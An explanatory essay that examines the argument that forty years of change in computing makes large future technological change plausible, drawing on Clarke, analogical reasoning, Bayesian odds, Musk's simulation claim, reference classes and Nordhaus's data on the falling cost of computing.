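# Judging Long-Range Technology Forecasts by the Last Forty Years of Change

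## The argument from forty years of computing

The argument from past change is that technology changed enormously over a past period, usually the last forty years of computing, so very large change ahead is plausible too. It concerns long-range forecasts, meaning forecasts about events ten or more years ahead, and people mostly use it to defend forecasts that sound absurd. They say that nobody in the mid-1980s could have pictured today's machines, so nobody today should dismiss a future just because it is hard to picture. The argument has a long history in disputes about space travel and is now common in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI). Elon Musk argues in much the same way, starting from the video game *Pong*, that people may be living in a simulation.

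### A Macintosh and a phone

The everyday version of the argument begins with two machines, the first Macintosh and a fairly cheap phone of 2026. Apple's press release (1984) gives the Macintosh's price, its memory and the cost of a modem, a device for sending data down a telephone line. *Apple Macintosh* (1984), a report by the research firm Datapro, adds the disk, the screen and the weight. Google's *Explore the Pixel 10a Specs* describes the phone. The connection speed in the right-hand column is the worldwide mobile average for December 2025, from Tech Africa News' *UAE Tops Global Mobile Internet Speeds, Libya Lags Behind* (2026).

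| | Macintosh, 1984 | Pixel 10a, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, ignoring inflation | $2,495 | $499 | one fifth |
| Working memory | 128 kilobytes | 8 gigabytes | about 65,000 times |
| Storage | 400-kilobyte disk | 128 gigabytes | over 300,000 times |
| Dots on the screen | 175,104 | 2,617,920 | about 15 times |
| Connection, bits per second | 1,200 (modem, $495 extra) | 105.7 million | about 88,000 times |
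| Weight | 23 pounds with accessories | 6.5 ounces | about one fifty-seventh |

A one-megabyte photograph would have taken nearly two hours to reach the Macintosh. At the average mobile speed of 2025, it takes less than a tenth of a second. In 1984, 8.2 percent of American households owned a computer, according to the Census Bureau's *Computer Use in the United States: 1984*. The bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* reports 89 percent for 2016, based on a different survey.

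From here the speaker needs only one more step. If forty years did that, the next forty may bring something just as strange.

The table does make the past look more uniform than it was. Computers improved fifteenfold or three-hundred-thousandfold depending on the row, so no single figure describes how much they changed. Someone at the time could also have pictured part of the phone. The Macintosh already had icons, windows, and cutting and pasting, and Steve Jobs, then Apple's chairman, called this way of working "the future direction of all personal computers" in the press release. He was largely right. A Macintosh owner who picked up a Pixel would probably find the icons familiar but be startled by nearly everything else, including the camera, the satellite positioning and the lack of a telephone cord.

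### What Roser concludes

Max Roser gives about the plainest published version of the argument in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), an essay built around a large timeline. The timeline starts with stone tools 3.4 million years ago, and people control fire 2.4 million years later. Agriculture, writing and the wheel come several thousand years apart, and after 1800 the inventions follow so closely that Roser had to stretch the scale to fit them in. He notes, for example, that many people were alive for both the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, which lasted less than a minute, and the moon landing sixty-six years later.

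He is more careful than many who argue this way. He writes that looking back can remind people that the future "might look very different from the world today", without naming a particular technology. He also names none when he concludes from the history that he will "likely see technologies in my lifetime that appear unimaginable to me today".

Roser also argues that AI could change the world more profoundly than the other innovations he mentions, but he gives further reasons for this. He says that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so intelligent machines could speed it up. He adds that AI is advancing quickly and that many experts see a real chance of human-level AI within decades. A reader could accept either the timeline or these reasons without accepting the other.

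For nearly all of the same timeline, people died in much the same world they had been born into. Crichton, later a novelist, wrote in *The Shape of the Future*, a book review for the Harvard student newspaper, that this was still possible a few generations before his own. A farmer in 3000 BC who reasoned from past change would have forecast almost no change, and he would have been right. The argument leads to a startling future only because recent change was fast, and it works only if change stays fast. Roser thinks change has been accelerating, which would help the argument, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

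### The three conclusions

People who argue from past change may be trying to establish any of three conclusions, which differ greatly in strength. For example, they might be discussing the forecast that by 2066 a robot will do all the housework in an ordinary home.

1. Strangeness is a poor reason to reject a forecast. Example: "A robot that does all the housework sounds like science fiction, but so would a Pixel have done in 1984, so how it sounds settles nothing."
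2. Change of similar size is likely. Example: "The machines in an ordinary home in 2066 will probably differ from today's about as much as a Pixel differs from a Macintosh."
3. This particular forecast is credible. Example: "Given what happened to computers after 1984, people should expect the housework robot by 2066."

A few examples from computing of strange-sounding things that came true are enough to weaken the objection that a forecast sounds too strange. But they add no support for the robot forecast, which may have had none to begin with.

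A speaker who says that change of similar size is likely has to give some reason to think the pace will hold. Even if it does, the direction of change can't be inferred from its size. A world with housework robots would be very different from the present one, but so would a world in which most people had moved into serviced apartments and nobody owned a vacuum cleaner. The history of computing fits both futures equally well, so it is no reason to think the robots more likely. The speaker needs evidence about what robots can do now, what they cost and how quickly they are improving.

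In conversation, people can easily slide from the weakest of these claims to the strongest. A sceptic calls the robot absurd, and the defender cites the Macintosh in reply. The sceptic then admits that seeming absurd proves little, and both go on talking as though the robot had become more likely.

### Clarke's two failures

The argument guards against rejecting strange forecasts. Forecasters also tend to picture the future as the present with improvements, so nothing strange gets into their forecasts in the first place. The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke dealt with both problems in two chapters of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), each titled "Hazards of Prophecy". The Fabius Maximus website reprinted abridged versions as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) and *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future* (2017).

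Clarke calls one fault "failure of nerve", in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. His best-known example is Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer who wrote, at about the time the Wright brothers were building their aeroplane, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry a person a long distance through the air. Newcomb allowed that a wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might make this possible. But flight required no such discovery, because the basic facts were already in print. Clarke thinks Newcomb went wrong because he tried to marshal the facts of aerodynamics without understanding the subject. When he heard of the Wrights' success, Newcomb conceded that flying machines might just be possible but said that they could never lift a passenger as well as a pilot.

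Clarke considers failure of imagination more forgivable. Here the forecaster handles the known facts correctly, but vital facts are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could work out the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never learn what they are made of. The spectroscope, which reveals the chemical elements in a source of light, later made this possible, and within fifty years of Comte's death most of astronomy was the physics of the stars. Comte's mistake was to say that people could never gain this knowledge. Clarke does not blame him for failing to imagine the spectroscope, since nobody could have.

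The two faults need different remedies. Newcomb could have read the aeronautical literature, which would have served him better than an analogy with some earlier surprise. For cases like Comte's, where there was no relevant literature to read, Clarke recommends going back one lifetime, to 1900, and asking how much of today's technology would have been incomprehensible to the keenest scientific minds of that time. This uses the argument from past change to train people to keep an open mind, but it doesn't produce a forecast.

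Clarke also distinguishes between two kinds of invention that the phrase "they could never have imagined it" can describe. He says Archimedes or Leonardo would be amazed by the workmanship of a diesel engine but would soon understand how it worked. They would not understand a television set or a nuclear reactor, because they lacked the necessary concepts. By that test, the Pixel is a less extreme case than its numbers suggest. An engineer in 1984 knew about microprocessors, radio and screens made of dots, so the phone's capabilities would have been astonishing, but most of its principles would have been familiar. The most likely exception is the software, since Google promises "natural, back-and-forth conversations" with an AI assistant in its *Pixel 10a* announcement.

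At the end of the chapter on nerve, Clarke writes that calling a project fantastic is no argument against it, which is the modest conclusion about strangeness. He then says that most events of the previous fifty years had been fantastic, and that people can hope to anticipate the future only by assuming that this will continue. Here he claims that change of similar size is likely, or at least tells forecasters to assume so. He has also just said that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice if people want it enough, which would make many particular forecasts credible at once. His examples do not support that, because he picked cases where the doubters were wrong and does not count the times when doubters were right. He concedes in passing that some ideas deserve ridicule when he contrasts the electric light bulb with a "wild-and-woolly dream like perpetual motion". Physics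 rules out perpetual motion, regardless of how odd it sounds.

On his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly describes what he calls the futurist's dilemma, that any believable prediction will be wrong and any correct one will be unbelievable. This may be a fair description of how forecasters feel, but it is too strong if taken literally. Jobs's remark about the Macintosh was both believable and mostly correct. And even if every correct prediction were unbelievable, most unbelievable predictions could still be false.

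### Terms, and why forty years

In an analogy, people reason from a known case, the source, to an unknown case, the target. Here the source is computing since the mid-1980s, and the target is the technology of the next forty years. A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups a new case to estimate what will happen. Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out rather than from the details of the case at hand.

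Trend extrapolation is forecasting by continuing a measured past rate of change. Working memory doubled sixteen times in the forty-two years between the Macintosh and the Pixel, so someone who extrapolated would expect sixteen more doublings by 2068 and a phone with about 500 terabytes. An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. During the steep middle part, it can be hard to distinguish from growth that will never stop.

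Forty years is a natural span for this argument because it is within living memory but beyond most planning. A sixty-five-year-old was an adult in the mid-1980s and can confirm the past changes from memory, while very few firms or governments have plans for the 2060s against which anyone could check the forecast. The argument does not depend on the exact number of years. Clarke used fifty years in one chapter and a lifetime in the other, and Roser also used a lifetime.

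The choice of technology matters much more than the exact number of years. Computing has probably changed more since 1984 than anything else in an ordinary house, whereas the same forty years of bathtubs would support a forecast of little change. A speaker who argues from computing has already chosen a reference class, usually without defending the choice.

### Evidence that bears on the argument

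Whether strangeness should count against a forecast depends partly on logic and partly on how often strange-sounding forecasts have come true compared with ordinary-sounding ones. That comparison has to include the failures that nobody now remembers. Scored collections of old forecasts help, as do earlier uses of this same argument, provided that someone also looks for the cases where it led people to wrong conclusions.

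To judge whether change of similar size is likely, a researcher needs measured rates of improvement, in computing and outside it, and evidence of how long such rates tend to last. The best test is a hindcast, in which the researcher gives a forecasting method only the data up to a past date and compares its forecast with what followed.

The premise that people cannot picture what they have not seen is a psychological claim that experiments can test. Much of the experimental work concerns fixation, in which known examples or assumptions restrict the ideas a person produces. A familiar example is the nine-dot puzzle, which people fail because they assume a boundary that nobody drew. Other experiments test whether forecasters do better when they reason from similar past cases. A particular forecast, such as the one about the housework robot, also needs evidence about its own subject, which facts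 about the Macintosh cannot provide.

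## What an analogy with the past can prove

An argument by analogy concludes that two things alike in some respects are also alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher who argued in 1785 for life on other planets. Reid pointed out that, like the Earth, the planets orbit the sun and get their light from it, and several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures inhabited them. No one has yet confirmed life on another planet. Among later philosophers, John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the planets, while Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because its conclusion was so modest.

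The argument from past change has the same form. People infer from a technology's resemblances to computing that it will also change enormously. The argument's strength depends on how relevant those resemblances are to such change, and on how much the speaker concludes from them.

### Why counting similarities fails

Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy. Mill reasoned that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90 percent chance that they agree in any further one. But there is no agreed way to count properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and whoever makes the argument also chooses which ones to list. A Macintosh and a housework robot both have a plug, a circuit board, a warranty and a manual. Noting that both also come in a cardboard box would add a fifth similarity, but it would give no better reason to expect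 robots to improve as fast as computers did.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out analogies in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Similarities run across the rows, and causal relations run down the columns. The known similarities are the positive analogy and the known differences are the negative analogy. The encyclopedia credits both terms to John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy covers what is known about the source but not yet about the target, including the feature in dispute. Part of the table for the housework robot might look like this:

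| | Computers, 1984 to 2026 | Housework robots, 2026 to 2066 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Run software on microchips | Run software on microchips |
| Negative analogy | Most working parts could shrink enormously | Arms must stay big enough to lift a laundry basket |
| Neutral analogy | Most households ended up owning one | Unknown |
| Neutral analogy (the feature in dispute) | Memory grew about 65,000 times and prices fell | Unknown whether robots will improve on that scale |

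Hesse thought an analogy was acceptable only if the similarities were causally connected to the feature in dispute and the target lacked nothing essential to how the source works. Physicists once learned a good deal about heat by treating it like a flowing fluid. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that the total amount of heat can change, because a constant total was central to the theory of fluids.

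Her causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve things that lightning had in common with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. He suggested that metal points would therefore attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause connecting this property with the other twelve. This was good reasoning, and a defender of the argument from past change could similarly list many technologies that improved quickly, without explaining why they did. However, Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run an experiment on the year 2066, and the nearest substitute is a hindcast.

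Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, says the arguer must state a connection, in the source, between the similarities and the feature in dispute. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. In his example from geometry, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, so a mathematician might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To check the analogy, she should go through the proof about rectangles and see whether anything it relies on is missing in three dimensions, however much or little a box looks like a rectangle.

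### Smaller, cheaper and faster

For computing, the connection is fairly easy to state. Chips consist largely of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and for decades engineers kept finding ways to make them smaller. This let them fit more transistors on each piece of silicon, and because the cost of processing the silicon rose much more slowly than the number of transistors, each one became cheaper. For most of that time, a smaller transistor also switched faster and used less power. In most engineering, people have to trade price, speed and power use against each other. A faster car, for example, usually costs more and burns more fuel. Shrinking transistors improved all three, and engineers could then shrink them again.

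This explains the Pixel's huge gain in memory and shows where to expect similar gains. Flash storage and camera sensors are also chips, so they share the cause. Screens share much less of it because dots too small to see are useless, so the number of dots grew far less than the memory did. Solar panels contain silicon too, but they have to cover a large area to catch sunlight, so manufacturers had to make them cheaper by other means. A battery stores energy in its materials, so one half the size generally holds about half as much, and a washing machine still has to be large enough to hold a load of laundry.

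Bartha's test gives different results for different parts of the housework robot. The robot's computer benefits from whatever improves computers in general, but its arms, motors and battery do not, because they have to lift physical objects such as saucepans. A defender of the forecast can therefore use the analogy to argue that robots in 2066 will have plenty of computing power, but will need other evidence that anyone can build a cheap and reliable hand.

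Even in computing itself, the causes of past progress may not continue. Transistors consist of atoms, so engineers cannot keep shrinking them for ever. Chip speeds stopped rising steeply in the mid-2000s, mainly because faster chips became too hot. Designers have since found other ways to improve performance, and may find more, but these are different causes of progress, with their own limits. Anyone who argues that the next forty years of computing will match the last forty should explain what will cause that progress.

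One case can be enough to generalise from if the cause carries over, although critics sometimes object to the argument from past change because computing is only one case. Galileo's telescope showed him points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain tops before it reaches the valleys, so he concluded that the moon had mountains, and he estimated their height. He could draw this conclusion from Earth alone because light and shadow work the same way in both places. The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule for analogies exists, and thinks that every good analogy depends on some local fact of this kind. For the argument from past change, nobody has identified a fact that covers technology as a whole.

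### What seeming absurd is worth

The sceptic who calls the housework robot absurd is treating absurdity as evidence against it. To see how strong that evidence is, suppose that 60 percent of the things that later happened had once seemed absurd, and that 95 percent of the things that never happened had also seemed absurd. Both figures are invented, since nobody has measured either. Now take 1,000 forecasts, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true.

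| | Seemed absurd | Seemed ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Never happened | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Of the 915 forecasts that seemed absurd, 60 came true, which is about 6.6 percent. The same answer follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence turns up when a claim is true divided by how often it turns up when the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.95, or about 0.63. A 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. Multiplying these odds by 0.63 gives about 0.070, which is a 6.6 percent chance.

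So learning that a forecast sounds absurd should lower its probability from 10 percent to 6.6 percent, which is too small a drop to justify dismissing it. The sceptic presumably expected a much bigger drop. Someone who believed that only 5 percent of the things that happened had ever seemed absurd would put the forecast at about 0.6 percent. Examples from computing can show this person that 5 percent is much too low. Raising that figure to 60 percent lifts the forecast from 0.6 percent to 6.6 percent, and both sides might understandably mistake this elevenfold rise for evidence that the robot is coming.

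But the rise only corrects the sceptic's mistake, and the forecast is still below the 10 percent it started at. More examples will hardly help, because even if everything that ever happened had once seemed absurd, the forecast would reach only about 10.5 percent. The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that strangeness is a poor reason to reject a forecast, but it cannot make a particular forecast credible. To get from 10 percent to 50 percent, the defender needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, which means it is nine times as likely to appear if the robot is coming as if it is not. A robot that had cleaned a hundred ordinary kitchens without supervision might qualify.

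The invented table also gives the sceptic some support. Of the 85 forecasts that seemed ordinary, 40 came true, or 47 percent. Absurdity is weak evidence on these figures mainly because almost every forecast seemed absurd, so learning that another one does should barely change our estimate of its chances. Sounding ordinary is rarer and should raise that estimate a lot. Someone choosing between an absurd forecast and an ordinary one, with no other information, should choose the ordinary one.

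People who reason from memory will overestimate how often absurd ideas come true. An absurd idea that comes true usually leaves something behind, such as an aeroplane or a phone, along with a story about the expert who laughed at it, while most failures leave nothing. If people remember half of the 60 absurd forecasts in the table that came true but only one in a hundred of the 855 that didn't, they will remember about 30 successes and 9 failures. They will conclude that absurd ideas come true about three times in four, when the real figure is below 7 percent. Clarke's collection of mistaken doubters has this problem. Stories about successes can also become exaggerated over time, so that people remember an idea that was merely ignored as one that everybody called impossible. The only way to avoid these errors is to use forecasts and reactions that somebody wrote down at the time, including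 the dull ones.

Bayesian reasoning gives another reason to doubt that an analogy adds evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with background knowledge and changes a probability when they learn something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the facts in an analogy are usually part of the background already. Everyone in the robot dispute knows that computers have improved since 1984, so mentioning it again shouldn't change anyone's estimate. In practice it may, because people forget to use what they know. The reminder can help someone correct an estimate that left computing out, but adjusting an estimate that already allowed for it would count the same evidence twice.

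The encyclopedia distinguishes between calling an idea probable and calling it plausible, meaning that it deserves investigation. Many good analogies establish only that an idea is plausible, but they at least single out one idea. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical force inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell. He suggested that electrical force therefore weakens with the square of distance, as gravity does. The analogy singled out that law from many possible ones. The argument from past change does not single out any forecast. It removes an objection to the housework robot, but it removes the same objection to robot butlers, underwater suburbs and a future in which everyone stops bothering with housework.

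### Musk and the two rectangles

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, has drawn a much bigger conclusion from the history of computing. According to The Washington Times (2016), he was answering questions at the Code Conference in California when he gave what he called the strongest argument that people are probably living in a simulation. The fact-checking site Snopes prints his remarks at greater length, and they come to roughly this:

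1. Forty years earlier, video games meant *Pong*, which was "Two rectangles and a dot." By 2016 millions of people were playing photorealistic games together.
2. With "any rate of improvement at all", games will become indistinguishable from reality.
3. There will probably be billions of computers and set-top boxes that can run such games.
4. The chance that people are living in "base reality", meaning the world that isn't a simulation, is therefore one in billions.

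The history of games is accurate enough, but "any rate of improvement at all" does not guarantee that games will become indistinguishable from reality, because things can improve forever without getting very far. For example, the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1 − 1/2ⁿ after *n* terms, so it keeps growing but never reaches 1. Suppose, in invented units, that games are 100 units short of being indistinguishable from reality. If they gain 40 units in the next decade and 20 in the one after, and the gain keeps halving, they will improve every decade but never gain more than 80 units in total, so players will always be able to tell them from reality.

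Musk allowed for a slowdown. He said that the rate of progress could drop "by a thousand" and asked his audience to imagine the world 10,000 years ahead. But 10,000 years at a thousandth of the 2016 rate would bring only ten years' worth of progress at that rate. By his own figures, games needed to be within about ten years of becoming indistinguishable from reality when he spoke. Those ten years have passed, and nobody has trouble telling a game from reality. A million years at the slower rate would bring a thousand years' worth of progress, provided that the rate never fell further and nothing else got in the way.

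That proviso is the missing premise. Musk's argument requires future gains to add up to more than the remaining gap, which is a much stronger claim than that there will be gains. In 2021 he returned to *Pong* and asked what "that trend continuing" implied about reality (Cuthbertson, 2021, *Elon Musk cites Pong as evidence that we are already living in a simulation*). This wording makes the assumption explicit but gives no reason to believe that the trend will continue for long enough.

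A defender could reasonably reply that games don't have to improve without limit, because they only have to fool human beings, whose eyes and ears pick up a limited amount of detail. The gap is therefore finite, and no known law of physics prevents engineers from closing it. This seems to me a better argument than Musk's, but it depends on facts about eyesight and the limits of computers rather than on how much games have improved since *Pong*.

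Musk also argues that either people will create simulations that nobody can tell from reality, or civilisation will end. He repeated this on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018, according to *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says*. He leaves out the possibility that games stop becoming more realistic and people carry on playing them. Airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, so a technology can level off without civilisation ending.

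Even perfect games would not complete Musk's argument that we live in a simulation. Players have bodies outside the game, whether they are playing *Pong* or wearing the best virtual-reality headset imaginable. For people to be living in a simulation with no body outside it, the computer would have to produce minds as well as pictures. Better graphics are no evidence of that, since nobody thinks the rackets in modern tennis games are closer to having feelings than the rectangles in *Pong* were. Musk drew on a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was more careful and openly assumed that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. Bostrom's conclusion was also conditional: if people deny that they live in a simulation, they are not entitled to believe that their descendants will run lots of simulations of their ancestors.

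The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti and the cognitive scientist Andrew Smart argue in VICE's *Elon Musk Is Wrong. We Aren’t Living in a Simulation* that nothing connects the progress from *Pong* to modern games with the conclusion that people live in simulated worlds. In Bartha's terms, Musk has not stated the connection in the source. They also say that some gaps are conceptual, so small improvements never bridge them: "Making bigger bows and stronger arrows will never lead to an H-Bomb." This is true, and it is a good objection to treating all progress as movement along a single line. But they also claim that a simulated world is impossible, which needs a separate argument about what simulations are. The bow example doesn't provide one, because people did build hydrogen bombs, though not by improving bows.

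### Which past cases count

A more cautious defender might drop the examples of *Pong* and the Macintosh and ask how often technologies of a certain kind arrive on time. This means choosing a reference class, and there are usually several. The housework robot belongs with consumer electronics, which often became cheap quickly. It also belongs with household appliances, many of which do much the same job as they did in 1984, and with the domestic robots people have already promised. The answer would probably differ from class to class.

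Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A forty-year-old smoker who runs marathons might want to know his chance of reaching eighty. He would get one answer from the figures for smokers and another from the figures for marathon runners. Narrowing the class to forty-year-old marathon runners who smoke may leave too few people for a useful figure, and narrowing it until it fits him exactly leaves only him, whose age at death is still unknown. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency. These include some that treat probability as a degree of belief, because their defenders must still specify which evidence a reasonable belief should follow. He thinks that part of the problem goes away if every probability is a probability given some condition, such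 as being a smoker, but he concedes that people still have to decide which condition to use when they act.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, although these methods cannot settle the probability for a single individual. A weather forecaster can check, over hundreds of days, that it rained on about 30 percent of the days to which she gave a 30 percent chance. Someone forecasting the housework robot for 2066 will have only one outcome to check.

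Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, have argued about this for years, mostly in debates over when advanced AI will arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of a mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky (2005) claimed that no past situation was similar enough to allow an outside view. He said that the method needs past cases that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated draws from the same urn. He argued that analogies do not qualify, and that people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing did not mention needing such data.

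Hanson seems right that the standard is too high. Builders learn something from how long earlier kitchens took, even though those kitchens aren't random samples from a single population. But Yudkowsky's complaint about choosing the analogy afterwards applies directly to the argument from past change, because its defenders almost never pick technologies that have changed little, such as bathtubs.

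In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky gives an example of what he calls "reference class tennis". A forum user named taw had classed belief in a technological "Singularity", roughly an explosive growth in machine intelligence, with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that such beliefs had a success rate of 0 percent. Hanson preferred the class of past jumps in the rate of growth, of which he counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Another transformation looks hopeless when judged by taw's class, but like something that occasionally happens when judged by Hanson's. Neither class is unreasonable, and the choice between them largely determines the answer.

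Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, once recommended using the outside view much more. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) instead proposes that people stop using the phrase. Besides its original sense, he found people using it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, gut feelings about what is likely, and the "anti-weirdness heuristic", or considering an idea less plausible because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class, and he thinks the rest benefit from a good reputation they haven't earned. He describes analogy as like a reference class "but with lower standards", since it allows fewer cases and looser similarities.

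In a critical review below the post, a reader objects that people misuse many good words, such as "truth", and we don't have to abandon those words. The reader recommends asking people what they mean instead. Kokotajlo calls this more moderate proposal sensible but stands by his own. Another commenter keeps the term for reasoning from patterns rather than from mechanisms, and that distinction does seem real.

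Kokotajlo's advice would help both sides of the debate about the housework robot. The sceptic who says "on the outside view, this is science fiction" is using the anti-weirdness heuristic, and the defender who says "on the outside view, look at computing" is using an analogy with one case. The phrase "outside view" hides the fact that neither has counted anything. To count, they should write down several reasonable reference classes before looking up how the members turned out, and then report the results for all of them. The range may be embarrassingly wide, but it would reflect how uncertain the forecast is.

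### Ideas nobody has had yet

Karl Popper thought that some forecasts were impossible in principle. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argues that nobody can predict the future course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. The crucial step is that a person who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. To predict the spectroscope in detail in 1835, Comte would have needed to know that each element produces its own pattern of light, which was most of the discovery.

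Popper was attacking theories that claimed to have found laws of history, but he did not reject every social forecast. For technology, his argument counts against detailed forecasts that depend on discoveries nobody has made, and equally against sceptics who are sure that no such discovery will come.

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford draws a related conclusion from the history of science. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their best theories, even when the evidence of the time supported the alternatives just as well. General relativity, for example, had not occurred to physicists before Einstein. Stanford calls such theories "unconceived alternatives" and concludes that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

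This is itself an argument from the past, and it does better on Bartha's test than most because Stanford gives a reason why earlier scientists missed things. He argues that human beings are bad at exhausting the possibilities in theoretical science, which applies to today's scientists too. A critic can reply that there are far more scientists now, with better instruments, so they may miss less. Stanford was also writing about scientific theories, so applying his argument to technology requires an extra step. Still, engineers have probably not thought of every way to build a robot that can load a dishwasher, or of every problem such a robot will run into. Unconceived alternatives are therefore a reason for wider uncertainty, though optimists tend to consider only the undiscovered solutions and overlook the unforeseen problems.

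The usual reply to Popper and Stanford is that people can often forecast performance without knowing the mechanism. Someone in 1984 could extend the trend in memory chips without knowing how factories would make them in 2026, just as a statistician can estimate the winning time of the next Olympic marathon without knowing who will win. Engineers may keep a trend going with methods that nobody predicted. This reply works where there is a measured quantity with a history and some reason to expect the history to continue. It would not have helped Comte, since spectroscopes had no past performance to extend. Even a correct forecast of performance also leaves open how people will use the technology. A forecaster in 1984 could have got the Pixel's eight gigabytes about right without foreseeing that people would use them to take everyday photographs.

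### One blocked route

Suppose a sceptic shows that one design for a housework robot cannot work because its motors would need a battery too heavy for the floor. Another design might still work, since somebody may find lighter motors or run the robot from a wall socket. To show that the technology is impossible, the sceptic has to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion machines of any design. Newcomb wrote as if he had a similar law against aeroplanes, but he did not.

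The defender has an easier task in one respect, because a single working route is enough. But refuting a sceptic's proof of impossibility does not produce one, and the route has to work by the date in the forecast. A sceptic who says "not by 2066" need not deny that the robot could be built later.

How much a blocked route should lower a forecast depends on whether the other routes could fail for the same reason. Suppose, to use invented figures, that engineers have five independent approaches to the robot, each with a 10 percent chance of success by 2066. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If a sceptic proves that one of the five is hopeless, the chance falls only to about 34 percent. But approaches to the same problem are seldom independent. If all five need a cheap hand that can pick up a wet glass without breaking it, and nobody can make one, the chance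 falls to zero.

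## How fast technologies have improved, and how far trends can be projected

Differences in yearly rates of improvement compound into much larger differences over forty years. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles twenty times, growing by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. At 3 percent a year it grows by a factor of 1.03⁴⁰, about 3.3, and at 1.5 percent by about 1.8. A gain of 1.8 makes a washing machine somewhat better, while a million-fold gain produces a computer that a Macintosh owner of forty years ago would hardly recognise.

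### What a calculation costs

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and compared each with a person doing sums by hand. His unit of computer power is a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in eighty seconds. Early machines helped only a little. In a 1909 comparison by Burroughs, which made adding machines, a clerk took nine minutes to work through a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, after inflation.

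Almost all of this fall came after 1945, and its pace varied a good deal. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates into ordinary yearly percentages.

| Period | Fall in the cost of computing per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | under 1% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 19% | 3.2 years |
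| 1985–95 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

A forecaster in 1940 who extended the existing trend would have expected computing to cost nearly as much in 1980 as in 1940. One who extended the trend of 1975–85 for another decade would have expected the cost to fall about ninefold, when it actually fell about 1,700-fold. So trend extrapolation has failed badly even in computing, the usual example of a dependable trend. Both forecasters would have been too cautious, which a defender of the argument from past change could cite in its favor. But neither could have told from the earlier figures that the rate was about to change, or in which direction. Nordhaus could not explain why progress was slow in the 1960s and 1970s.

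His index covers only calculation, so it leaves out much of what makes a phone better than a Macintosh, such as its size and internet connection. He also warns that the figures from before 1945 are crude. For later machines he had to join several generations of speed tests, so small errors could have built up. To check, a colleague had a Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this test, the computer was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the index's estimate of 410 billion.

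Processor performance on standard tests grew by 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003 but by only about 22 percent a year afterwards, according to González (2018) in *Trends in Processor Architecture*. Growth slowed because the chips ran too hot, as their voltage did not fall as fast as their transistors shrank. Over forty years, performance would grow about 19 million-fold at the first rate and about 2,800-fold at the second.

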